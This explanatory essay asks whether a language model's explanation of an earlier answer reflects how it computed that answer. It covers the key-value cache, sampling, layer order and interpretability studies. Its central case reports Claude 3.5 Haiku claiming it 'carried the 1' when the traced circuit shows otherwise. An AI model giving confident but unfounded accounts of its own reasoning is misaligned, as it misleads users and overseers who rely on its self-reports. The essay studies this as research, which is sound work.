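# What a language model can know about how it produced its earlier answer

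## How a language model answers a question and then explains its answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Users often ask a chatbot why it gave an answer or how it worked the answer out, and the model usually replies with a fluent explanation. Whether that explanation has anything to do with how the model produced the answer depends on what the network keeps of its earlier work and how much of that it can use.

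*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined both how a model adds and how it explains its answer. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The researchers asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3+5+1=9). Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found that the network had computed the sum differently.

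### How Haiku got to 95

A person can learn very little by looking at a network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while running. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a second network that imitates part of the first and is easier to interpret. This replacement model has 30 million units, which they call features, and a person can often tell what makes a given feature active, such as a particular word or a number ending in 6. For a single prompt, they worked backwards from the answer, computed how strongly each active feature had increased or decreased the activity of the others, and discarded the weak connections. This left a graph of steps from prompt to answer.

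In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied what each feature in the addition graph did by recording its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found several routes running in parallel. On one, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a total near 92. On another, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds one for a total ending in 5. Another route has intermediate precision. The routes combine only late in the computation, giving 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The 9 in the tens place therefore comes from an estimate of size, and nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a one.

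A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by suppressing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, which was still about the right size but had the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92. It produced 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the size route but not the last-digit route. It is hard to see how the two routes could fail separately if they were one procedure.

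Lindsey and colleagues checked whether Haiku added the same way in conversation as it did when given a bare sum. They traced back from the 95 in the chat and found the same set of features.

The researchers report that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are successes. The replacement model also misses some of what the original does, which could include a carrying step. There is some evidence that such networks contain information about carries. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers that could read carry values off the activations of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. But when Dalton swapped the relevant activations between 64 pairs of problems, the model never gave the answer that the changed carry should have produced, and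 a more elaborate kind of swap worked 12.5% of the time at best. Nobody has shown, then, that the model uses this carry information to add.

Haiku most likely reached 95 without carrying the 1. Its explanation correctly shows that 36+59 is 95, but is wrong about how Haiku got the answer.

A model may explain its own addition wrongly because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, it learns to add and learns to explain addition by different processes. People's writing is full of sums worked out by hand, and a model can learn to explain addition by imitating them. No text shows what a network does between reading 36+59 and producing 95, so training has to build the ability to add directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, says only that this "may" be happening. The conjecture is a natural one, because learning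 to explain sums the way people do would not by itself make the explanation match the circuit.

### What happens in one pass

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Commercial developers rarely publish the dimensions of their best models, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives them for two models that anyone can download. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

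At every token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 2,880 numbers in this model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start of a pass, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. It then goes through this model's 36 layers in a fixed order, and each layer adds to it.

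A layer has two parts. The attention part compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. Information moves from one token to another only in this step, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using what attention has gathered.

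In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) followed one calculation through these steps in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using questions like "what month is six months after August?" By layer 15, information about the "six" has reached the last position of the prompt. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 18, that position holds the month and the six separately, and the researchers could swap either one and change the answer accordingly. Then 28 neurons in layer 18 add the two. Groups of these neurons track the total on cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 or 10, which again looks like several partial results computed in parallel rather than a column sum. August is the eighth month, so the total is 14, which later layers turn into February. After layer 18, the researchers could no longer cleanly swap the input month.

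The number 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer, but Feucht and colleagues showed that it was present in the computation. They copied the middle of this computation into a plain addition prompt, and Llama then gave the sum they had predicted in over 60% of cases (counting some odd ones in which it answered 114). An accurate explanation of "February" would therefore have to mention the 14. An accurate explanation of some of Llama's wrong answers to month questions would also have to mention the sum, because the same test showed that Llama had added correctly and then converted the total to the wrong month.

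When the last layer has finished, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. If token *i* has the score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For OpenAI's model that makes 201,088 probabilities, which add up to one. A separate procedure, sampling, then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text, and the next pass starts from a text that is one token longer.

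Some systems get more than one token out of a pass. In speculative decoding, which *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current model with extra modules for predicting several tokens ahead. These methods change the speed of generation, but the output at each position is still a set of probabilities for tokens.

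### Later passes write the explanation

The pass that produced 95 only assigned probabilities to possible next tokens, with a high probability on 95, so its output could not include a description of how it worked. The researchers then asked their second question, and the model wrote its explanation about ones and tens over a few dozen new passes, each adding a little more text. The word "carried" came from one of these later passes, which took the whole conversation so far as input and computed a likely next token.

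This holds for every explanation of an answer already given, even when the user asks for it immediately or the model adds a "because" to its own reply without being asked. The model always generates the first word of the explanation in a later pass than the last word of the answer.

When a model writes out its working *before* it answers, later passes can use that text. Dalton tested this on multi-digit addition by letting Olmo write out its steps and then blocking attention to particular steps. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carries disturbed later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements of similar length. Dalton also gave the working written at one stage of the model's training to versions from the other stages. Working from the fully trained version raised accuracy in all of them, so the text itself contributed to the answers whichever version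 received it. Haiku was told to answer in one word, so it wrote no working between the problem and its answer, 95.

A confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation that is not based on the process it describes. Haiku's account of carrying the one looks like a clear example, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a general problem in which models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision. Checking whether an explanation is true is not enough to identify a confabulation, because a true explanation can also be one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) separates accuracy from what he calls grounding, which requires that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. For example, a model may correctly describe itself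 as a transformer, the standard type of language model, merely because it was trained to. Similarly, if Haiku really had carried the one, it might still have written the same sentence only because that is how people explain sums.

A model writes its explanation in later passes than its answer, but the explanation can still be good if the model has adequate records of the earlier passes, just as a historian with good records can write a good account after the event. One popular view is that a model has no records except the transcript. *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a chatbot remembers only what it wrote and immediately forgets its thought process, so its explanation can match its earlier reasoning only by coincidence. This argument is based on how the service works from the outside, where the user's software resends the whole conversation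 each time and nothing else.

A commenter on the post objected that the network would then rebuild its earlier internal states from the same text, and that those states could influence the new answer. The commenter has a point, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so a new question at the end of a conversation does not change what the network computes at the positions before it. While a conversation is in progress, the network usually does not need to rebuild these states, because it stores some of the vectors from earlier tokens. The experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026) relies on a later turn being able to draw on those vectors. The post is right that the pass itself is gone, but internal states from it can still be available, stored or rebuilt, along with the words.

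That leaves two questions. The first is which parts of the earlier pass's computation survive, which layers can access them in later passes, and whether a model explaining itself uses them or works only from the text, as any reader could. The model could have privileged access to its own earlier work only if it uses them. Privileged access means a way of learning about its own states that is more reliable than any available to an outsider with the same or fewer resources.

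Haiku made up its account of the sum, and a person who had worked out a two-digit sum slowly might have explained it better. But people confabulate too, like the patient in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) who picked out a picture of a shovel and then said that one needs it to clean out the chicken shed. A person explaining an earlier choice is also describing something that has already happened.

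## What each earlier token leaves in the cache

The forward passes that produce an explanation can use the key-value cache as well as the text of the conversation. The cache stores vectors the network computed for earlier tokens, and the attention mechanism determines which vectors are stored.

### Keys and values

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out the formulas for a modern transformer. Take one layer and the token at position *j*. The layer first normalizes the residual stream vector that enters it: it divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each number by a scale that training has fixed. Call the result *n<sub>j</sub>*. The attention part of the layer consists of several heads, each of which compares tokens using its own matrices. For each head, the layer computes a key and a value:

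*k<sub>j</sub>* = *R<sub>j</sub>* *W<sub>K</sub>* *n<sub>j</sub>*

*v<sub>j</sub>* = *W<sub>V</sub>* *n<sub>j</sub>*

*W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* are matrices that are fixed after training. *R<sub>j</sub>* rotates the key by an amount that depends on the position, so that attention can account for the distance between two tokens. The cache contains only these keys and values, for every layer and every token so far.

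A later token at position *p* reads them by means of a query, *q<sub>p</sub>* = *R<sub>p</sub>* *W<sub>Q</sub>* *n<sub>p</sub>*, which the same layer computes from the later token's own residual stream. The weight that position *p* gives to position *j* is

*w<sub>pj</sub>* = exp(*q<sub>p</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*q<sub>p</sub>* · *k<sub>i</sub>* / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key and the sum runs over all positions up to and including *p*. What the head gets from the earlier text is the weighted sum

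Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>pj</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*.

If there were only two positions, with scores of 2 and 0 in the exponents, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the head would get a blend of the two values in those proportions. The key therefore affects how much of an earlier position's value a later token takes. Another fixed matrix then converts the blend into a vector the layer can add to the residual stream at *p*. A query is compared only with keys from its own layer, which restricts when a later pass can use an earlier result.

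The pass that gave 95 a high probability ran at the last token of the prompt, before 95 was in the text, so the record of that pass is in the last prompt token's keys and values. The token 95 got its own keys and values one pass later, when the network took it in as input.

### What the network keeps and what it discards

Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. It has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward part. Each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key and value. Meta chose this arrangement partly to make the cache smaller. Keys and values have 128 numbers each, as *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient attention, confirms.

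| What one pass computes at one token | How many numbers in Llama 3.1 8B | In the cache afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, all layers | 32,768 | Yes |
| Values, all layers | 32,768 | Yes |
| Residual stream entering each layer | 131,072 | Only through the keys and values |
| Queries | 131,072 | No |
| Attention weights | 1,024 for each position it attends to | No |
| Feed-forward neuron activations | 458,752 | Only through what they added to the residual stream |
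| Output of the last layer | 4,096 | No |
| Next-token probabilities | 128,000 | No |
| The sampler's random draw | Outside the network | No |

The attention weights would help explain an answer because they show which earlier words a head drew on, but the network discards them as soon as it has formed the weighted sum. A later pass can compute its own attention weights, but those show what the later token attends to.

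The cache doesn't store neuron activations, but it can keep their results. In the month calculation, 28 neurons in layer 18 of this same model added 8 and 6 and wrote the result, 14, into the residual stream. Every later layer computed its key and value from that stream, so the cache entries from layer 19 on can include the 14. Layer 18 computed its own key and value before its neurons acted, so its entry doesn't include the result.

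The last layer's output is used only to compute the next-token probabilities and isn't cached. If a network settled a question only in its last layer, the cache would contain the information used to make the decision, but not the decision itself. The probabilities are also discarded once the next token has been sampled. If a model answered 95, for example, neither the text nor the cache would show how probable 95 was.

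### A million bits for one token

The size of the cache follows from the dimensions. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores

32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 65,536 numbers.

At the usual 16 bits per number, a token's cache entry takes up 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the cache entry is about 60,000 times larger than the token. If a conversation filled the model's context window of 128,000 tokens, the cache would take up about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights.

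Even so, each layer's keys and values hold less information than the residual stream they are computed from. They total 2,048 numbers, while the residual stream has 4,096. Normalization first removes the vector's overall length. The linear map to keys and values then halves the number of dimensions, so the normalized vector could change in at least 2,048 independent directions without affecting that layer's keys and values. Other layers use different matrices, so a difference that is invisible in one layer's entry may well show up in the next.

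Not every transformer has to lose this information. The small model Qwen3-0.6B also stores 2,048 numbers per layer, but its residual stream has only 1,024, according to the dimensions Qasim and colleagues list. Its keys and values could in principle preserve everything about the residual vector except its magnitude.

The weights and the tokens up to position *j* determine every key and value at *j*, because the formulas above contain nothing random. The cache therefore adds no information to the weights and the text, even though a million bits of storage may seem enough for a detailed account of how the network reached its answer. Similarly, a printout of the first million digits of pi fills a thick book, but someone who already has a program for computing pi learns nothing from it.

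### Throwing the cache away

Qasim and colleagues tested this redundancy on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed the keys and values from the residual stream entering each layer and compared them with the cached ones. In every layer with ordinary attention, the two matched exactly. They then asked each model to explain why the sky is blue and had it write 30 tokens twice, always taking the most probable token. One run used the cache, and the other processed the whole text again at each step. Each model wrote the same 30 tokens in both runs, but the run without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

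Thirty tokens from one prompt is a small test, but further tests support the result. On 500 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark, rebuilding the cache from the residual stream left every answer unchanged in the five models that use ordinary attention throughout. Qasim and colleagues also ran two small models on the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from "What is the capital of Australia?". Whichever layer they chose, the output exactly matched the output for the Australia question, which was Canberra. So the network was not storing the France question anywhere outside the residual stream.

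The exception was Gemma 3 4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and each key encodes the token's position within that window. The simple rebuilding method ignored this, and Gemma's benchmark score fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. The values still matched exactly, and a program that tracked the windows could rebuild the keys correctly too. The simple method was missing information about positions, which reveals nothing about how Gemma had reached its answers.

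Qasim and colleagues call the cache "entirely redundant", meaning that its entries can be rebuilt. Their memory-saving system uses this idea to store 5 kilobytes per token for Gemma instead of the cache's 136. The computation needed to rebuild an entry depends on which vector was saved. A layer's key and value can be computed from the vector entering that layer with one multiplication. Recovering the entries of deeper layers from a vector saved at the bottom of the network requires running all the layers in between, which repeats the original computation. The network also depends on the detail in the entries. When Qasim and colleagues compressed the projections of two small models to half their rank, which by one measure preserved over 95% of them, at most about 15% of the output tokens still matched.

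In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard assumptions about the architecture and training, two different texts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. They looked for counterexamples among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model they tested. They also recovered texts from the vectors, using an algorithm that tries candidates for the first token until the network produces the vector observed at that position, then does the same for each later token. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered every token of the ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes on average.

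Given the weights, the text and the vectors therefore determine each other, although Nikolaou and colleagues worked with the full residual stream and the cache holds only projections of it. But the search for the text runs the network many times, while a later token attending to an earlier one takes only one weighted sum per head. Information can therefore be present in a vector but impractical to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the difficulty as computational, since there is a single correct text and the problem is to find it efficiently.

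The cache adds no information to the weights and the text, because anyone who has both can recompute it. This matters for whether a model could know something about itself that an outsider could not.

### Rounding errors

Two runs on the same text can produce slightly different vectors because computers round, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for instance, 1230 + 23.4 rounds to 1250, so the 3.4 is lost before the next addition. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference between the vectors can decide which one the model picks.

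*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how this happens in an ordinary server. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, even though they always took the most probable token, so chance should have played no part. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The replies differed because the load on the server affects how many requests it processes together, and so the order in which it adds numbers. After the researchers rewrote the routines that do this addition to use a fixed order, all 1,000 replies were the same. A complete explanation of why eight replies said "New York City" would therefore have to include the load on the server.

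*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports that results vary with the type and number of graphics processors. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small Llama-style model produced identical outputs on repeated runs when the number format stayed the same, but its outputs in two different 16-bit formats agreed only 41% of the time.

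*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) challenges the claim that the cache is redundant by comparing runs with and without it on three open models. In one 16-bit format, the two methods gave different text in all 31,500 pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the identical outputs that Qasim and colleagues found. The 16-bit figures also fit badly with each other, since the average divergence between the two output distributions is above 10 in one part of the paper and about 0.11 in another. A more useful control experiment repeated the comparison with 32-bit numbers on 600 problems per model. No token changed, so the two methods compute the same function and differ only in rounding.

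Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts it picks. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model of this type write answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same texts through a second program running the same weights. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Ma and colleagues wanted the original choices for training, so they stored them next to the cache, which does not normally include them.

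The original cache contains rounding errors from the original run that a rebuilt cache may lack. These could matter to someone investigating a near-tie like the one over Feynman's birthplace. But they are unlikely to give the model self-knowledge, since there is no reason to think a model can tell a rounding error from any other part of a number.

### Why B?

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, the sampler picks B, and the user asks why. The sampler's random draw is one cause of that answer, but neither the weights nor the cache contains it.

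*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the sampler in a way that separates the effect of the token probabilities from the effect of chance. The sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number drawn from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel), and picks the token with the highest total. The logarithms here are −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, a difference of 0.41. The sampler therefore picks B whenever B's random number exceeds A's by more than 0.41, which happens in exactly 40% of draws.

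A true answer to the user's question would say that the network gave A a probability of 60% and B 40%, for whatever reasons in that pass, and that random sampling then picked B. The cache holds keys and values from the layers that led up to those probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. The only record of the sampling is the letter B in the text.

The pass that computed the probabilities of A and B finished before the sampler drew a letter, so its keys and values are the same whichever letter was drawn. B then gets its own entry, which the network computes from the letter and the text before it, exactly as it would if a person had typed the B. B had a probability of 40%, so drawing it added about 1.3 bits to the conversation (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.4), and the network then wrote a million bits of keys and values for it.

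A model that answers the user by arguing that B is better than A may be right about B, but its explanation of why it wrote B is wrong, because the network gave A a higher probability. To explain this correctly, the model would have to find signs in the cache that A had been more probable and infer from the B in the text that B was sampled by chance.

Some questions about the draw can't be answered from any surviving record, such as whether the model would still have said B if A had been slightly more probable. If B's random number was 0.9 higher than A's, B would have won until A's probability passed 71%. If it was only 0.5 higher, B would have lost once A reached 62%. Both margins are consistent with the observed B, and the sampler didn't save the actual one. Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes only a few integers, so that a program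 can replay the draw and answer such questions. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) infers the random numbers afterwards from the text, but this yields numbers that could have produced B rather than the ones that did. Even a replay's answer depends on the sampler, because other ways of drawing with odds of 60 to 40 would give different answers.

The sampler also divides all the scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. At 2, they become 55% and 45%. The network computes its scores before the sampler applies the temperature, so the cache after a given text is the same at any setting. A model can only estimate its temperature from how random its own writing looks.

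Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, treated a correct guess of this kind as a modest form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that anyone who reads the text can make the same guess, and tested whether models have any advantage over other readers. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. Models asked for a crazy sentence nearly always answered "high", and models asked for a factual one answered "low", largely regardless of the real setting. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance or than the judgments of other models that read the same sentences.

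Song and colleagues conclude that the models showed no privileged access to their temperature. This is unsurprising because the temperature setting never enters the network. The experiment is a good check on claims of introspection, but it does not test whether a model has privileged access to something the cache does hold, such as the intermediate value 14 in the calculation from August to February.

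## Which layers can read an earlier result

A later token can use a cached result only if it can read it with enough layers left to process it. In Llama's month calculation, layer 18 wrote the 14, so the cache entries from layer 19 up can include it. A later token can read those entries only from its own layer 19 up, because each layer reads only the cache entries for that same layer.

### The layer-order rule

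Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, state that in an ordinary transformer, a layer at a later token can attend to earlier tokens only through that same layer's keys and values. Those keys and values reflect what the layers below did at the earlier token, but not what the layer itself or any higher layer did there.

Suppose layer 20 of a 32-layer model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, writes a result into the residual stream at the last token of a question. Layer 21 is the first layer to receive the result, so its key and value are the first that can carry it. When the user later asks for an explanation, layers 1 to 20 run without access to the result at every token of that explanation. Layer 21 can attend to it, which leaves twelve layers, 21 to 32, to turn it into words.

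| Layer that writes the result | First layer of a later token that can read it | Layers left, counting that one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 27 |
| 20 | 21 | 12 |
| 31 | 32 | 1 |
| 32 | None | 0 |

Later tokens can't read a result from layer 32, because there is no layer 33 to compute a key and a value from it. The result can affect them only through the token that the sampler picks.

At the later token, layer 21 finds the result by comparing its query with the stored keys, and it builds that query from what layers 1 to 20 have computed about the user's question. If those layers don't yet represent that the user is asking about an intermediate step, layer 21 may give that step very little weight. Layers 22 to 32 may still read the result, since it often stays in the residual stream and enters their keys and values too, but fewer layers remain after them to use it.

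Layer 21 can read the result as directly at the 500th word of an explanation as at the first, provided the entry is still in the cache. But each step that builds on the result has to happen in a later layer than the step before it. If one token combines the result with something else in layer 21, the next token can use the combination only from layer 22 on, and other tokens can use whatever it adds only from layer 23 on. No further step is possible after layer 32, the last layer.

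### A written word starts again at layer 1

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a transformer can pass information from later layers to earlier ones only through its chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. Suppose the last layer of a 32-layer model has just computed the name "Lennon". Once the sampler picks "Lennon", the next pass feeds that token's vector into layer 1, and all 32 layers can use the name at that position and every later one.

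Only the word makes this trip. Whatever made the network favor it stays behind in the cache, at the layers where it arose.

A model's own text therefore has an advantage over the record of its computation. If an explanation opens with "I carried the 1", every layer of every later token can use those words. If that sentence is false, a stored result that contradicts it may be readable only from halfway up the network, after the lower layers have already processed the sentence.

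Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a measure on this idea. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a system can carry out between one readable token and the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a closely related measure in a standard transformer:

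depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the residual stream vector, and *S* is the number of tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can calculate a long sum by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, so a sum of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds.

For Llama 3.1 8B with a full context of 128,000 tokens, the formula gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624 operations in a row. With a single token, it gives 32 × (48 + 0 + 17) = 2,080. The full context therefore lengthens the longest chain by only about a quarter. The network processes most of the extra text in parallel, so a long conversation adds few steps that can depend on each other unless the network writes some of them down.

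### Does the model forget everything between tokens?

In a transformer with a cache, anything that layers 1 to 20 wrote into the residual stream at an earlier token can be available for layer 21 to read at every later one. The common claim that a language model loses its whole working memory after each token, because it is a feed-forward network with no loops, is therefore false for such a transformer. The LessWrong post on why chatbots don't know why they did something makes a version of this claim. In one respect, a standard transformer even retains more than the earlier recurrent networks, because it adds new entries to the cache and leaves the old ones alone, while those networks carry a fixed-size state from token to token and have to overwrite parts of it to make room.

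Still, the claim is partly right, because some results never reach the cache and the lower layers can't use all of those that do. Suppose layer 12 works out, at one token, that a passage is sarcastic. At the next token, neither layer 12 nor the eleven layers below it can read that conclusion. The network has to work it out again from what those layers provide, or read it at layer 13 or above. The lower layers therefore process every new token without any of the higher layers' conclusions about earlier tokens, except those the model has put into words.

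How much this weakens an explanation depends on how early in the network the model computed the reasons for its answer. A later token has more than twenty layers in which to use reasons that were complete by layer 10, but only two if they were not complete until layer 30.

### Counting the routes

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, has made the best-known case that transformers can in principle introspect on their past states. vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, summarizes the argument. A transformer has two channels. The residual stream carries information up through the layers at each position, and the keys and values carry it across positions at each layer. Information can go up and across in any order, so to get *m* positions forward and *n* layers up it has

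C(*m*+*n*, *n*) = (*m*+*n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

possible routes. The summary concludes that it is "architecturally incorrect" to say that such models cannot introspect on earlier states.

For two positions and two layers, the formula gives C(4, 2) = 6 routes. Suppose the information starts in the keys and values of layer 21 and has to reach a token two positions later by layer 23. Each route is specified by how many positions it covers at layers 21, 22 and 23, so the six routes are 2-0-0, 0-2-0, 0-0-2, 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1. On 2-0-0, the later token reads the information at layer 21 and carries it up to layer 23. On 0-0-2, the information moves up through the layers at its original position, and the later token reads it at layer 23. On 1-1-0, the token in between reads it at layer 21, and the later token reads it from that token at layer 22.

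Between the bottom and top layers of a 32-layer model, *n* is 31, and about 5,000 tokens of text give more than 10<sup>80</sup> routes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This does refute the claim that access is impossible, but one route would have been enough for that, and the size of the number adds very little. A network with random weights has exactly as many routes as a trained one, and it can't explain anything. The number also grows with distance. From layer 21 to layer 32 there are 12 routes to the next token and about 470 trillion to the token 100 positions further on, yet nobody would expect the older result to be easier to read. Nor are the routes separate pipes, since in Llama 3.1 8B all those that arrive at one position end up in the same vector of 4,096 numbers. And because every route goes up or forward, the number of routes from layer 32 to layer 10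 of a later token is zero, however long the text. (Writing a word is the exception, and the formula doesn't count it.)

Training is a better reason to expect that models use some of what they store. Sheffield and colleagues note that training constantly adjusts a transformer's middle layers so that what they compute at one position helps with later positions. This encourages a network to store whatever helps it predict later text. It is less clear that training encourages a network to store or look up what it would need to describe its own computation accurately, because, as with addition, the network has no accurate descriptions to learn from.

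vgel also has some evidence on how far up the network a model gets before it can report on an earlier state. While a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the start of a conversation, vgel added a vector standing for "cat" in layers 21 to 42. vgel then removed it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To see when an answer formed, vgel converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The word "yes" began to gain probability only around layer 46. The layer-order rule would have let a later token read the added vector more than twenty layers lower down. vgel warns that this way of looking at middle layers can mislead, and an answer may be under way before it resembles a word. But if the pattern is real, a model needs a good deal of depth to get from a readable state to a statement about it.

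### When the first step comes too late

Two-step factual questions are a good test of whether depth matters in practice, because the network has to find one fact before it can look up the other. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and tested six open models, which are now old. For this prompt, a model first has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't mention, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The researchers discarded prompts that a model could still answer with part of the text removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", since the model might get those right without identifying Lennon.

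To find the layer at which "Lennon" appears, they took the vector at the word "Imagine" from one layer and put it into an unrelated prompt that gets the model to name and describe whatever the vector stands for. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the first step as done at that layer. They compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

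Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, finished the first step at layer 8.9 on average when it went on to answer correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Signs that the information had moved from "Imagine" to the last word of the prompt appeared mostly in the middle layers, and the final answer usually became readable after that. This fits the layer-order rule. If "Lennon" first appears at layer 12, the last word can't read it before layer 13, and the layers that are good at looking up facts about Lennon may come earlier than layer 13.

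The evidence from the other models is weaker. In three of them, the first step also came 0.2 to 2.1 layers later in the failures, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it came slightly earlier. The method found the missing name in only 41% to 78% of cases, so these averages leave out many prompts.

The researchers' other experiment, called back-patching, tests the explanation more directly. They recorded the vector at a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at a lower layer in the same position. The architecture rules out this transfer in a normal run. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the prompts the model had got wrong. For the prompts it corrected, the network already contained the necessary knowledge, and running the recorded vector through the lower layers was enough to produce the answer.

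But that figure is generous, because Biran and colleagues counted a prompt as fixed if any combination of a higher and a lower layer worked, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 combinations. Some of the successes may be luck, and nobody could use the method without knowing in advance which combination to pick. Once the model has written "John Lennon", every layer can read the name, and Biran and colleagues expect that letting the model write out its steps would work far better.

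A later study, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found exceptions to the pattern of one step per group of layers. It used a similar method of reading vectors on Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J, with questions of up to four steps. Results became readable in the expected order for two-step questions, but the order could reverse for four-step questions, an effect the study calls layer-order inversion. In Llama, the final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate name was readable at the subject of the question only from layer 5.6.

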